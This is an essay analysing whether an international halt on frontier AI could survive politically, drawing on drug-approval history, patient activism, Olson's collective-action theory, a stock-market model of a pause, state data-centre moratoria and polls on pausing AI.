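In a Phase 2a trial, doctors gave 71 patients in China either a placebo or the drug on one of three dosing schedules. After 12 weeks, patients who took 60 mg once a day could breathe out an average of 98.4 ml more air than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20.3 ml less. The result is promising, but the four groups averaged fewer than 20 patients each, and the trial's main purpose was to test safety.

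In July 2026 Insilico Medicine announced the start of a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, the first of its drugs to reach that stage. The trial is to enrol 320 patients and treat them for 52 weeks, and nobody will know whether the drug helps patients over a full year until the trial ends.

Rentosertib is also weak evidence for what a halt would forgo, because Insilico Medicine designed it with specialised tools for biology and chemistry, and such tools would mostly stay legal under the MIRI draft. The case for frontier AI in medicine depends on general models eventually doing much better, perhaps by working out the biology of ageing or by running whole research programmes. That may well happen, but there is no treatment yet to prove it.

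### How far clinical trials limit the pace

Even a far more capable AI would have to wait for human bodies to respond to treatment. Insilico Medicine says it takes 12 to 18 months on average to find a drug candidate, compared with the usual two and a half to four years. An AI that did this work instantly could save at most another 18 months per drug. Faster discovery does not shorten the human trials that follow. Rentosertib's Phase 3 trial alone, which comes after two earlier phases, will treat each patient for a year.

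Better AI could speed up medicine in other ways. Historically, about nine in ten drugs that entered human trials were never approved, so an AI that chose targets more reliably could produce many more successes from the same number of trials. It could also find early signs that a drug was working, which would let regulators accept shorter trials. But people would still have to take the drug for long enough to show that it is safe, which could mean many years for a treatment meant to slow ageing.

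Bostrom similarly argues that AI slightly short of human level would probably not cut death rates quickly, because new treatments need extensive trials and then have to reach patients around the world. The timing model nevertheless assumes that death rates fall as soon as superintelligence succeeds. A ten-year lag makes little difference to the calculation for a young person. But someone with a remaining life expectancy of five years would have only about a one-in-seven chance of surviving it, so the patients with the strongest reason to want AI early are the least likely to benefit.

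The lag also delays the political benefit of resuming. A government that left a halt would first have to rebuild its AI industry, then wait for new models to find treatments and for trials to test them. It could not expect to show voters an approved drug before the next election, or probably the one after that. It could still offer the hope of new treatments, which patients have sometimes fought hard for.

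Policy causes some of the delay. According to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*, Insilico skipped the larger Phase 2b trial in China and went straight to Phase 3. Regulators can shorten the path to approval if they accept more uncertainty, and a patient movement persuaded the FDA to do this in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

### AIDS activists and faster drug approval

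In the 1980s a diagnosis of AIDS usually meant death within a few years. In October 1988 about a thousand protesters, many of them from the activist group ACT UP, surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland and demanded faster access to experimental drugs. Later that month the agency issued rules allowing it to approve drugs for life-threatening diseases after Phase 2, without a separate Phase 3 trial. Thousands of patients received the drug didanosine outside clinical trials before the FDA approved it in 1991. In 1992 the agency created a general route called accelerated approval, which let it approve drugs based on indirect signs of benefit, such as immune cell counts, and ask companies for firmer evidence later.

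The activists had several advantages. They were mostly young people with a fatal disease who lived close together in a few large cities, and many had experience of political organising. They also had powerful allies, because the Reagan administration wanted lighter regulation and drug companies wanted faster approvals. A similar alliance of patients and industry could form against an AI halt.

The activists asked for something quite different, though. They wanted particular drugs that already existed, and they knew which agency was withholding them. They also did not always want faster approval. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, which had grown out of ACT UP, urged the FDA not to grant accelerated approval to saquinavir, an early version of a new kind of HIV drug, until a larger trial had shown whether it worked. Patients who knew the science had come to worry about drugs that reached the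 market without good evidence. Some patient groups might likewise accept a slower path for AI if they thought the faster one was dangerous.

### Stem cells and a treatment that did not yet exist

The dispute over embryonic stem cells more closely resembles an AI halt, because the treatments did not yet exist. Researchers first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998. The cells can turn into any type of tissue, so scientists hoped to use them to replace cells lost to diabetes, Parkinson's disease or spinal injury. Collecting them destroyed an embryo, which many Americans considered wrong. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to research on cell lines that already existed. Private and state-funded research stayed legal.

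Patients and their families campaigned for stem-cell research in California. Robert Klein, a property developer whose son had diabetes, led the campaign for Proposition 71, which would let the state borrow $3 billion to fund it. Patient groups supported the measure, as did the actors Christopher Reeve, who was paralysed, and Michael J. Fox, who has Parkinson's disease. It passed in November 2004 with 59% of the vote. Doctors had not yet treated anyone with embryonic stem cells, and the first human trial did not begin until 2010.

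So people can organise around a treatment that does not exist and persuade a majority to pay for it, as they did within about three years of the federal limits. The campaign had some advantages that opponents of an AI halt might lack. Scientists could name the cells and the diseases those cells might treat, and families could point to one presidential decision that stood in the way. It is harder to say which patients would have benefited from an AI model that nobody has trained.

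AI companies could try to fill this gap with promises. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has already written about AI compressing a century of scientific progress into a decade. Häggström calls the idea inspiring but condemns the race to achieve it. A company could make the promise more concrete by showing that its last model before the halt had nearly found a cure for a disease. Patients with that disease would have something definite to ask for, and they would feel the forgone gain as an adjustment loss. A halt that began after frontier AI had produced a few famous cures would face much more pressure of this kind than one that began today.

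The federal limits lasted longer than the vote in California might suggest. Congress passed bills to loosen them in 2006 and 2007, but Bush vetoed both, and the limits remained until President Barack Obama lifted them in 2009. Patients had won over a majority in Congress within five years, but a president with a firm moral objection could still keep the limits in place for the rest of his term.

Californians who disliked the federal policy could fund the research in their own state, which probably relieved some of the pressure on Washington. The MIRI draft would rule out that option for frontier AI because it would bind every state and company in the countries that signed. Patients could still ask for more money for permitted medical research, but those who believed that only frontier AI could save them would have to campaign against the halt itself, and against voters who thought that ending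 it might kill everyone.

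## Investors, workers and regions that depend on frontier AI

People who earn money from frontier AI could oppose a halt sooner than patients would. They would feel adjustment losses within weeks, and many already have a company, union or trade association to represent them. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a small group like this can defeat a much larger one.

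Members of a group benefit from its success whether or not they help, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. Suppose that ending a halt would be worth $100 a year to each of 100 million households and $5 billion a year to one chip company, and that a campaign to end it would cost $200 million. Together the households would gain twice as much as the company. But no household would pay for the campaign, and a $100 donation would hardly affect the result. The company could pay for all of it and recover the money about two weeks after the halt ended.

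Large groups can still organise if they have a reason to exist besides lobbying. In Olson's "by-product theory", as Econlib describes it, an organisation sells its members something they want and uses the surplus to lobby. A building union, for example, finds its members jobs.

The halt's supporters, like the households, would find it hard to organise. Protection from extinction benefits everyone, including people who did nothing to support the halt, so by Olson's argument the halt's opponents would be better organised.

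### A model of a two-year pause

In May 2026 the investor Peter McCluskey published a model of how a pause would affect American share prices. McCluskey wanted to protect personal investments and to predict how strongly people would oppose a pause.

The scenario starts in late 2027, when job losses and accidents persuade governments to treat AI as slightly more dangerous than nuclear weapons. From the start of 2028 an international agency restricts large data centres for two years. Spending on training falls by 90%, and AI capabilities improve at a fifth of their former speed. Companies use some of the spare computing power to serve customers. Other high-performance computing slows by 15%, while robotics continues almost as before. After the pause, regulation lets AI improve at half the unrestricted rate.

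McCluskey assumes that investors are mostly rational but panic briefly when the pause is announced, and that AI shares are not in a bubble beforehand. Without a pause, investors would expect economic growth to climb gradually to 30% a year by 2040. Interest rates in 2029 would be about 11% without regulation and 7% with the pause.

| Part of the market | Value before the pause | Immediate fall | Fall after one year |
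|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI laboratories | $3 trillion | 68.9% | 63.9% |
| Chip companies | $8 trillion | 56.2% | 49.5% |
| AI applications | $4 trillion | 43.6% | 34.1% |
| Large cloud companies, such as Microsoft and Google | $22 trillion | 34.1% | 23.8% |
| Other companies in the S&P 500 | $35 trillion | 12.0% | 0.6% |
| Whole S&P 500 index | $72 trillion | 27.8% | 17.6% |

At first, companies outside AI bear about a fifth of the total loss. A year later they have almost recovered, and AI companies bear 98% of what remains. Lower interest rates probably explain much of this recovery, because they make future profits worth more today. A company that earned the same profit every year forever would be worth 57% more at an interest rate of 7% than at 11%. Investors in broad index funds would therefore have less reason to complain after a year, but the owners of AI companies would still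 have a strong reason.

The length of the pause makes little difference to the first shock. The index falls 27.5% for a one-year pause, 27.8% for two years and 29.6% for four. Most of the fall must therefore come from factors common to all three, such as the initial panic and the expectation of tighter rules afterwards. If this holds for longer pauses, announcing a halt of decades would anger shareholders only somewhat more in the first week than announcing a halt of one year. However, the longest pause modelled is four years, and the third and fourth years add more to the fall than the second does.

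In the two-year scenario, by contrast, lost revenue keeps growing long after the pause because the later regulation still slows AI down. AI companies earn $0.6 trillion less in 2028 than they would have without a pause, $2.2 trillion less in 2030, $25 trillion less in 2035 and $175 trillion less in 2040. But an investor who bought shares in 2030 would have paid a price that already allowed for the restrictions, so they would not feel the 2040 gap as a loss.

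McCluskey concludes that a moderately effective pause would create "medium-sized political pressures" to weaken it, but also expects strong opposing pressure from voters who fear for their jobs. McCluskey does not predict which side would win.

### How far to trust the model

McCluskey's results include an implied loss of $840 trillion in the AI sector's market value, which is impossible because the whole sector is worth only $37 trillion before the pause. The figure is 7.5 times the present value of the revenue that AI companies forgo, $112 trillion, so McCluskey's program probably multiplied that present value by a price-to-sales ratio. This would count later years twice, because a present value already includes them.

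The error does not seem to have affected the table. AI companies' immediate losses in the table add up to $15.8 trillion, or 14% of the forgone revenue. That share would make sense if companies kept about 14 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit.

The assumption of 30% growth is more doubtful. McCluskey calls it mainly a guess about what markets would expect in 2028. It is paired with AI revenue of $200 trillion in 2040, which is more than the world produces today. Furman's forecast of one extra percentage point would justify far less optimism about AI shares, so investors who believed it would have less to lose from a pause.

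McCluskey's published tests vary how central AI is to the economy and how much of AI's value depends on new training runs, but they do not directly vary the growth assumption. The immediate fall ranges from 18.9% to 35.9% across these tests, which suggests that a large fall is likely if AI shares are as valuable in 2028 as McCluskey supposes.

Storm (2026) argues that AI shares are in a bubble and that the productivity gains from AI will be too small to justify the spending. If the bubble burst before a halt, shareholders would have less wealth to protect. If it burst just after a halt began, they might blame the halt for losses that would have happened anyway.

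AI shares have already fallen considerably, even with no halt to AI development. The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5% on 5 November 2026, to about 12% below its October record. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November. According to Reuters, investors worried about financing and returns, and about whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data-centre construction. Share prices may therefore already reflect some of the cost of possible restrictions.

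### Shareholders, lenders and laboratory staff

Share ownership is common in the United States but very unequal. The Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances found that 58% of families owned shares in 2022, directly or through funds and retirement accounts, and that their median holding was about $52,000. If that money were all in an S&P 500 fund, the median shareholding family in McCluskey's scenario would be down about $14,500 at first and $9,200 after a year. That would be a serious loss for people about to retire, but most families would see it as a lower number on a pension statement and would have no obvious organisation to join. The richest tenth of households own nearly nine-tenths of all shares and have more access to politicians.

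Shareholders would be divided over a halt. *A New Kind of AI Worry*, from the Clark Center, describes a sell-off caused partly by fears that AI would destroy the business of established companies in fields such as software, accounting and legal services. A halt could protect those companies from better models, so their owners might support it.

A fall in share prices could also hurt people who own no shares, because shareholders who felt poorer would spend less in shops and restaurants. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute thinks shareholders' spending is a larger but more fragile support for the US economy than investment in AI.

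Lenders and suppliers also have money at stake. In a November 2026 securities filing, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. If a halt kept it from earning enough to meet them, the companies it had contracted with would lose orders and might sue. West (2026) told the US Senate's banking committee that AI infrastructure relies on complex and opaque financing, and that a bailout of the industry was arguably already under way. A government that had to rescue lenders in the first year of a halt would have its own reason to loosen the rules.

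Laboratory employees are few but increasingly rich. In July 2026, as OpenAI and Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, many of their employees stood to receive tens of millions of dollars, and some stood to become billionaires (Guggenheim 2026, in *AI & Tech Brief*). They fit Olson's description of a group that could pay for a campaign by itself. But some of them worry about AI. Guggenheim describes an evening in San Francisco at which people from Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation discussed how to give their money away, and the head of a large philanthropic group told them to expect a historic increase in donations for AI safety. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged 80% of their wealth to charity. Some of the money made from frontier AI could therefore help pay to defend the halt.

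### Builders

Construction unions are probably the best-organised group of workers who would lose from a halt. Goldman Sachs estimates that data centres have raised construction employment 319,000 jobs above its trend. CSIS's *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge* uses a ratio of about five person-years of work per megawatt of new data-centre capacity, and another six per megawatt of new power generation. A one-gigawatt data centre would need about 5,000 person-years to build, or 11,000 with a new power supply of the same size.

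The AI companies have tried to strengthen this common interest. OpenAI committed $1.5 million over five years to training and recruitment by the building trades' national federation, according to Axios' *OpenAI bets on union labor to scale AI infrastructure* (2026). Technology companies are spending tens of millions of dollars on training programmes, some of them run with unions, according to Fortune (2026). *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026) reports that electricians' and plumbers' unions have since joined OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone in an alliance against bans on data-centre construction. This is close to Olson's by-product theory, since the unions exist to find work for their members and can use the same staff and money to lobby.

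Other unions want to restrict AI. The Teamsters, who represent many drivers, are campaigning to require a human safety operator in autonomous lorries and taxis. A halt might help these drivers only a little, because driving systems are narrow AI and could remain legal. Office workers' unions could have a stronger reason to support a halt.

The builders' dependence on AI is also limited. Data centres account for 2.3% of US construction spending, or about $50 billion a year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use*. An electrician who loses a data-centre job can work on a hospital or a factory, though perhaps after months of unemployment or for less money. Some data-centre construction would also continue during a halt if companies still needed more capacity to run existing models.

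### Regions that turned data centres down

In 2026 many American states and towns considered banning new data centres, at least temporarily. They were mostly worried about electricity bills, water and noise. Their decisions show whether the promise of jobs and tax revenue is enough to persuade a region to accept data centres.

In April, Maine's legislature approved a pause of about 18 months on new data centres that use more than 20 megawatts. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because of one project, a $550 million data centre at a former paper mill in the town of Jay. The mill had provided about 22% of the town's tax base, and its closure in 2023 eliminated hundreds of jobs. After earlier plans for the site failed, Jay spent two years arranging the data centre. The project was expected to create more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones, according to *Governor Mills Announces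 Decision on LD 307*, from the governor's office.

Governor Mills supported a pause on data centres in principle and would have signed Maine's bill if it had exempted the project in the town of Jay. The town, the county's commissioners and the regional chamber of commerce wrote in favour of the project, and the state chamber of commerce asked for a veto, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers*. Legislators failed to override her veto, so one small town with a lot to gain had defeated a statewide policy.

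Governments negotiating a halt could face many towns like Jay, and would find it harder than a state does to give them exemptions. A state can exempt one data centre and keep most of the benefit of a pause, but a single exempt training run could produce the kind of model that the halt exists to prevent. A halt on training could still let Jay have a data centre that only ran permitted models.

Unions had a similar effect in Colorado. E&E News' *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules* quotes the sponsor of a bill to regulate data centres, who said it could never pass without labour's support. The sponsor added an incentive to win the unions over, but they still opposed the bill.

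In New York, by contrast, the legislature passed a one-year pause on new data centres in June, having started with a proposal for three years, according to the Rockefeller Institute. Governor Kathy Hochul replaced it in July with an executive order that took effect immediately. The order suspends state permits for new data centres above 50 megawatts for up to a year, while the legislature's bill would have applied from 20 megawatts.

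*New York contractors decry state's data center moratorium, the nation's first* (Thibault, 2026) reports the building industry's objections. The president of Long Island's building trades council argued against the pause in a newspaper essay, *Debate data centers on facts, not moratoriums* (Aracich, 2026). The moratorium immediately halted $10 billion of development, according to Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026). So far this opposition has not ended the pause. In early December a stricter law was on its way to Governor Hochul, with support from environmental groups and many residents of upstate New York, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026).

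New York had less to lose than some other states. According to ABC11's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026), the largest data centres had not been going there.

Voters elsewhere have also backed limits on the industry, choosing restrictions in 40 of the 41 local data-centre measures on the ballot on 3 November, according to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects. Ohio had 21 of the measures, and its voters already had some familiarity with data centres because the state has more than 200. In an October poll, 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new construction.

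*Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) lists incoming governors in Georgia, Maine and Texas who have called for a pause. Texas also has a fiscal reason to refuse data centres, because its sales tax exemption for them may cost the state a projected $3.3 billion.

The builders and their allies did best when a legislature or governor made the decision, and worst when voters decided directly. This fits Olson's argument, because people who would not organise a campaign can still vote. Angry neighbours are also a concentrated interest, because a family next to a proposed data centre has a large stake in it and knows who is responsible for the noise.

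These votes show that a region can refuse the gain from AI construction. They are much weaker evidence that people would give up AI itself, because a town that bans a data centre can still use any model trained elsewhere. Under a halt, nobody could buy a better model from another state, and the people who benefited from the rules would have no obvious nuisance, such as a noisy building, to cite in support of them.

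### Whether these groups would last twenty years

The plan to wait for enhanced researchers would take decades, so it matters whether the people who lost out when the halt began would still be fighting it twenty years later.

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik found that reforms passed by the US Congress tend to last if they break up the groups that opposed them and encourage others to invest in the new arrangements. In 1978, for example, Congress began to let airlines choose their own routes and fares. Several old airlines went bankrupt, others rebuilt their networks around the new rules, and low-cost airlines grew. After that, few companies would have gained from bringing the old system back.

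Farm subsidies linked to crop prices, by contrast, came back. A 1996 law replaced them with fixed payments that were meant to decline, but the farmers, their lobbyists and the congressional committees that looked after them all stayed in place. When prices fell, Congress gave farmers emergency aid, and in 2002 it restored support linked to prices.

AI laboratories might decline, as the old airlines did. They could sell access to existing models, but competition would probably lower the price, and they would have no new models to offer. Their researchers would move to permitted work or other fields, and someone who lost a job at 35 when the halt began would be 55 in its twentieth year. Construction workers would have moved on within a few years. Investors would have put their money into other industries, whose owners would have no reason to care about a ban on training AI. If some country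 stayed outside the agreement, however, money and researchers could move there, and workers at home would see them build up a foreign industry.

Three years after its paper mill closed, the town of Jay was fighting for a new investor, not for a return to papermaking. This is only a little evidence about regions, but if others behave the same way, places that lose data centres would stop asking for them back once other investment arrived.

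Cloud and chip companies seem more like the farmers. In McCluskey's scenario, the large cloud companies are still worth about $14.5 trillion after the immediate fall, and the chip companies $3.5 trillion. The MIRI draft would let them run older models and make chips for permitted uses. They would keep their lobbyists and many of their engineers, and could wait for a more sympathetic government.

The shareholders of companies that depend on AI would change during a long halt, but the new owners would also have a reason to lobby for its end. Someone who bought shares in a chip company after a 56% fall would have lost nothing from the halt, but could more than double their money if it ended and prices recovered. This incentive would fade only if investors stopped believing that AI would be profitable after a restart. A compute overhang could strengthen it.

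A halt would also create groups that wanted to keep it. In *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993), the political scientist Paul Pierson argued that policies change politics by giving people resources and encouraging them to make commitments that are hard to reverse. State pensions, for example, created a large group of pensioners with a reason to defend them. Inspectors who enforced a halt would depend on it for their jobs, as would some safety researchers. Companies that sold narrow AI might prefer not to compete with better general models.

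Ordinary workers could be the largest of these groups. Even Acemoglu, whose productivity forecast is low, told Guggenheim in July 2026 that AI could do 10% of jobs within ten years. Existing models might take over some of those jobs during a halt. But people would still spend twenty years training for careers that depended on AI not getting much better, and they would borrow against the income they expected from those careers. Ending the halt would impose an adjustment loss on them.

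Pressure from laboratories, builders and regions would probably be strongest in the first few years and then decline. Cloud and chip companies could remain powerful for much longer, especially if the halt left them a large and profitable business. By then, they would face opposition from groups that hardly exist today. The companies that lost out from airline deregulation had failed within about a decade, but Congress reversed its farm reform after only six years. A halt would therefore be most at risk from those who depend on frontier AI well before its twentieth year.

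## Whether voters notice gains they never received

Cloud and chip companies could pay for a campaign against a halt, but in a democracy they would eventually need voters' support. Most voters would not have lost a job because of the halt and would own few shares, so their losses would mostly be forgone gains. Psychologists and economists have studied how people treat such gains, mostly using mugs and other small purchases.

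### Experiments on forgone alternatives

The opportunity cost of a choice is the alternative people give up by making it. In *Opportunity Cost Neglect*, Frederick, Novemsky and colleagues (2009) asked 150 students to imagine that they could buy a DVD for $14.99. When the options were to buy it or not buy it, 75% said they would buy it. For another group, the second option was worded as keeping the $14.99 for other purchases, which means the same thing, but only 55% said they would buy the DVD.

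The effect also appeared with real money. Among 88 students who had just earned $10, the share who chose a $3.99 mug over a $10 one was 60% when the description mentioned the cash they would have left and 40% when it did not. Even when Yale students listed the advantages and disadvantages of two stereos, only 13% of those without a reminder wrote down anything else that the $300 price difference could buy, compared with 30% of those with a reminder.

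Later experiments mostly found smaller effects. Across 39 experiments with about 12,000 people, a reminder multiplied the odds of choosing the alternative by about 1.5. Without the experiments by Frederick and colleagues, the figure is 1.34, which would turn an even split into 57% to 43%. The early samples were small, and published effects from small samples tend to be exaggerated.

A halt is a public policy, so the most relevant experiment is in *Opportunity cost neglect in public policy* by Persson and Tinghög (2020). They asked 957 people, a mix of the Swedish public and international experts on health-care priorities, whether they would invest in a public health programme. A reminder that the money could fund other health programmes lowered support by six to ten percentage points. To their surprise, they could not reproduce the effect for private purchases. Young participants behaved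 like the American students, but older ones became more willing to buy after the reminder. The researchers had not planned to test for this age difference, so it may be due to chance.

These results give some support to Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect that most people would not feel a ban on AI research. But a single sentence made some participants notice what they were giving up, and opponents of a halt could repeat such a sentence for decades. A shift of six to ten points would matter if voters were split 55–45 over the halt, and much less if three-quarters supported it. A reminder about AI might also be less convincing than one about health spending, because money saved on one health programme can certainly pay for another, while nobody can say which cures a better model would have found.

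People may neglect opportunity costs more when a policy is meant to keep people safe. Tinghög says in *The psychology of opportunity costs* that decision-makers rarely discuss other uses of resources openly when patient safety is at stake. The law-review article *Out of Sight, Out of Mind* argues that voters who neglect opportunity costs demand policies they would otherwise oppose, and that this does substantial damage. If so, an AI halt could be popular even if it was a mistake.

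### Losses and missed gains

People also react more strongly to losing something than to not getting it. *Anomalies* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1991) describes an experiment with 77 students at Simon Fraser University. Some students were given a coffee mug and asked what prices they would sell it for. Others had no mug and chose between a mug and the money at each price. Both groups would go home with either a mug or cash, but the typical owner wanted $7.12 for the mug, while the typical chooser took the money once it reached $3.12.

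Kahneman and colleagues also asked residents of Toronto and Vancouver about wages. In one version, a company in a town with high unemployment and no inflation cut wages by 7%, and 63% of 125 people called this unfair. In another, inflation was 12% and the company raised wages by 5%. Only 22% of 129 people called this unfair, although the workers lost almost as much purchasing power. A halt would be even harder to resent than the 5% raise, because real incomes would still rise, just more slowly than they might have.

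People can also get used to having less. In a survey, Californian electricity customers who had frequent power cuts could choose a much more reliable supply at a 30% higher price. Only 5.8% chose it, while 58.3% preferred their existing service. Customers with a reliable supply were just as attached to theirs, and only 5.7% would have accepted frequent cuts for a 30% discount. Someone who had used much the same AI models for fifteen years might similarly see little wrong with them.

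Ending a halt would also expose people to a risk they had been living without, and people seem especially reluctant to accept new risks. In another study that Kahneman and colleagues describe, shoppers without children would pay an average of $3.78 to eliminate two kinds of injury from a $10 can of insecticide, each occurring 15 times per 10,000 cans. When the researchers asked what discount would make shoppers accept one more injury of each kind per 10,000 cans, 77% said they would not buy the insecticide at any price.

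Kahneman and Amos Tversky originally based their theory of loss aversion on hypothetical choices between gambles. When researchers repeated the questions with more than 4,000 people in 19 countries, nearly every one produced the same result as in the 1970s, according to IPS News' *The science behind human irrationality just passed a huge test* (2020).

The explanation is more controversial. *Crosspost on Hreha on Behavioral Economics* discusses two papers that dispute loss aversion, one of them by David Gal and Derek Rucker. They point out that an owner who keeps a mug is doing nothing, so inertia could explain the high selling prices. The difference matters most at the start of a halt. If people hate losses, investors and workers will fight hard over their adjustment losses, but if people are merely slow to act, they may accept those losses too. Later, either explanation would favour the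 halt, because it would by then be the policy already in place.

Expectations help determine what people count as a loss. If an AI company had convinced patients that a cure would arrive by 2035, not having it in 2036 could feel like a loss to them, even though they had never had it.

### Comparison with other countries

Voters cannot observe the income they would have had without a halt, but they can see how people live elsewhere. The economists Timothy Besley and Anne Case studied this kind of comparison in *Incumbent Behavior* (1995). Voters who see their taxes rise do not know whether their government has wasted money or faces higher costs. If neighbouring states face similar costs, voters can compare their own taxes with taxes there. In US data from 1960 to 1988, Besley and Case found that governors who raised taxes were more likely to lose office, but that tax rises in neighbouring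 states reduced this risk.

It is less clear that voters compare whole economies in this way. Mark Kayser and Michael Peress (2012) found that voters hold governments responsible when their economy does worse than other countries' economies, and are more forgiving of a downturn that affects everyone. Vincent Arel-Bundock, André Blais and Ruth Dassonneville (2021) later argued that the statistical evidence for this was weak.

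If every major country joined a halt, voters would have no country with better AI to envy. Growth would be lower everywhere, so a government that delivered 2% a year would look normal. Voters could still compare the present with the past. If AI had raised growth to 3% before the halt, they might notice the slowdown in the first few years. Twenty years later, many voters would be too young to remember the faster growth.

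Voters could compare their own country with one that stayed outside the halt. If frontier AI adds one percentage point to annual growth, an outsider that started equally rich would be 5% richer after five years and 34% richer after thirty. Voters would find the 5% gap hard to see without statistics. They would more easily notice a new medical treatment, especially if patients travelled abroad to get it.

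Success abroad would also make the danger seem smaller. If another country had trained better models for ten years without a disaster, voters at home could reasonably ask what the halt was protecting them from. Its supporters could reply that a superintelligence might give no warning before it killed everyone. That may be true, but it would be hard to persuade voters of it while a neighbouring country had better medicine.

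### Polls on pausing or banning AI

Most Americans say AI is moving too fast. In a March 2026 survey of 6,594 people by Blue Rose Research (2026), 57% said so, and only 2% said it was moving too slowly. In an Economist/YouGov poll that May, 71% said it was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

Majorities also support stopping for a while. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has called for a ban on superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 US adults in autumn 2025. The institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that 64% wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe, and 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development. At least 37% must therefore have supported both, although one means stopping and the other continuing. People may have used either answer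 to say they wanted more caution.

In September 2026, Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would pause advanced AI until a new federal regulator had set rules, and ban superintelligence. Voters supported it by 68% to 25%, with 63% of Republicans in favour, according to Common Dreams. Roussel and colleagues cite an earlier figure of about 60% support for a six-month pause in 2023.

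Support for a halt depends heavily on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, asked about a ban on building AI systems "more powerful than those currently in existence". The ban would apply "for the time being", until research had proved that stronger systems would be safe. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory safety measures and security standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. According to the institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the first result looks more like a rejection of unregulated AI than a call for prohibition.

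This is a bad sign for a long halt. Its opponents could promise to replace it with strict safety rules, without having to persuade voters that AI should be unregulated. Two-thirds of likely voters already preferred something like that in June. Supporters would have to explain why such rules would not be enough. The 63% who chose the ban may also have imagined that the research would take a few years rather than thirty.

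### Questions that mention a cost

Some pollsters have told people that caution would have drawbacks. According to Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77% of Americans wanted companies to build AI slowly and get it right "even if that delays breakthroughs". *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a Gallup survey in which 80% wanted the government to keep its safety and data-security rules for AI, even if the technology advanced "more slowly". Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters to compare the risk of limited regulation with the risk that strict regulation might let China lead.

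| Poll | Date | Cost mentioned | Chose caution | Chose speed or opposed the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | 2025 | Slower development of AI | 80% | 9% |
| Axios | May 2025 | Delayed breakthroughs | 77% | 23% |
| AI Policy Institute, formal safety review | June 2026 | Red tape and slower innovation | 65% | 19% |
| AI Policy Institute, government safety testing | June 2026 | Slower American AI and more government influence | 59% | 23% |
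| AI Policy Institute, international safety standards | June 2026 | Slower progress while China continues | 55% | 26% |
| Napolitan News Service | March 2026 | A possible Chinese lead | 43% | 33% |

Support for a halt is lowest when the drawback is a Chinese advantage. When likely voters in the June survey ranked two goals for AI policy, 71% put keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and preserving the country's strategic advantage first, while 17% put developers' freedom to innovate and bring benefits to the public first. Voters seem to care more about falling behind a rival than about missing what AI could do for them. A halt that also bound China would therefore remove the most effective objection in these polls, at least until people suspected China of cheating.

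The table cannot show how much the prospect of forgone gains would reduce support for a halt, because the policies differ from row to row and most are much milder than a halt. To measure that effect, a pollster would have to ask two similar groups about the same policy and mention the forgone gains to only one of them. The size of the forgone gains is also left vague, which makes the loss easy to accept. "More slowly" could mean a delay of six months or thirty years.

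An earlier survey question did mention economic gains, but without an estimate of their size. Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* reports the results from January 2024. Respondents read that faster development would make "our lives better and our economies richer" and that AI posed safety risks. 47% preferred to slow down, and 24% preferred to speed up.

A choice experiment could give a more precise answer. Researchers show people pairs of policies with randomly varied features and estimate how much each feature affects their choices. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses this method to study AI rules in the workplace, policing and warfare. In each area, people compare three pairs of proposals, which vary in whether they prioritize safety or innovation, whether governments or companies are responsible, and whether the rules are national or international.

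This design can show whether people prefer safety or innovation as an aim, but not how much innovation they would give up, because cost is not one of the features. Researchers studying a halt could add a cost, for example by telling respondents that the policy would leave a household on $80,000 a year about $4,000 worse off than it would otherwise have been. That is the loss after five years if frontier AI would have added one percentage point to annual growth.

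### Voters who expect AI to harm them

Many voters would not think of a halt as a sacrifice. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of about 1,300 US adults each. In June and July, 58% expected AI to harm employment over the next ten years, while 12% expected it to help. In February and March, 19% thought AI would be good for the economy and 38% thought it would be bad. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 70% of Americans expect AI to reduce job opportunities. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% in the same poll said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025.

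People who expect AI to take their jobs would not be impressed by a forecast of higher GDP. They would value a halt as protection against a loss, and by the reasoning of Kahneman and colleagues, avoiding a loss matters more to them than making an equal gain. But companies could keep replacing workers with existing models during a halt, and if unemployment rose anyway, these people would have less reason to defend the halt.

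Medicine is the main exception. Of the 13 areas in the Annenberg surveys, medical research is the only one where more people expect AI to do good (57%) than harm (16%). Among people aged 50 and over, 63% expect it to do good, compared with 43% of those under 30. Patient groups have campaigned for treatments that did not yet exist, and they would find many older voters who already believed AI could produce them.

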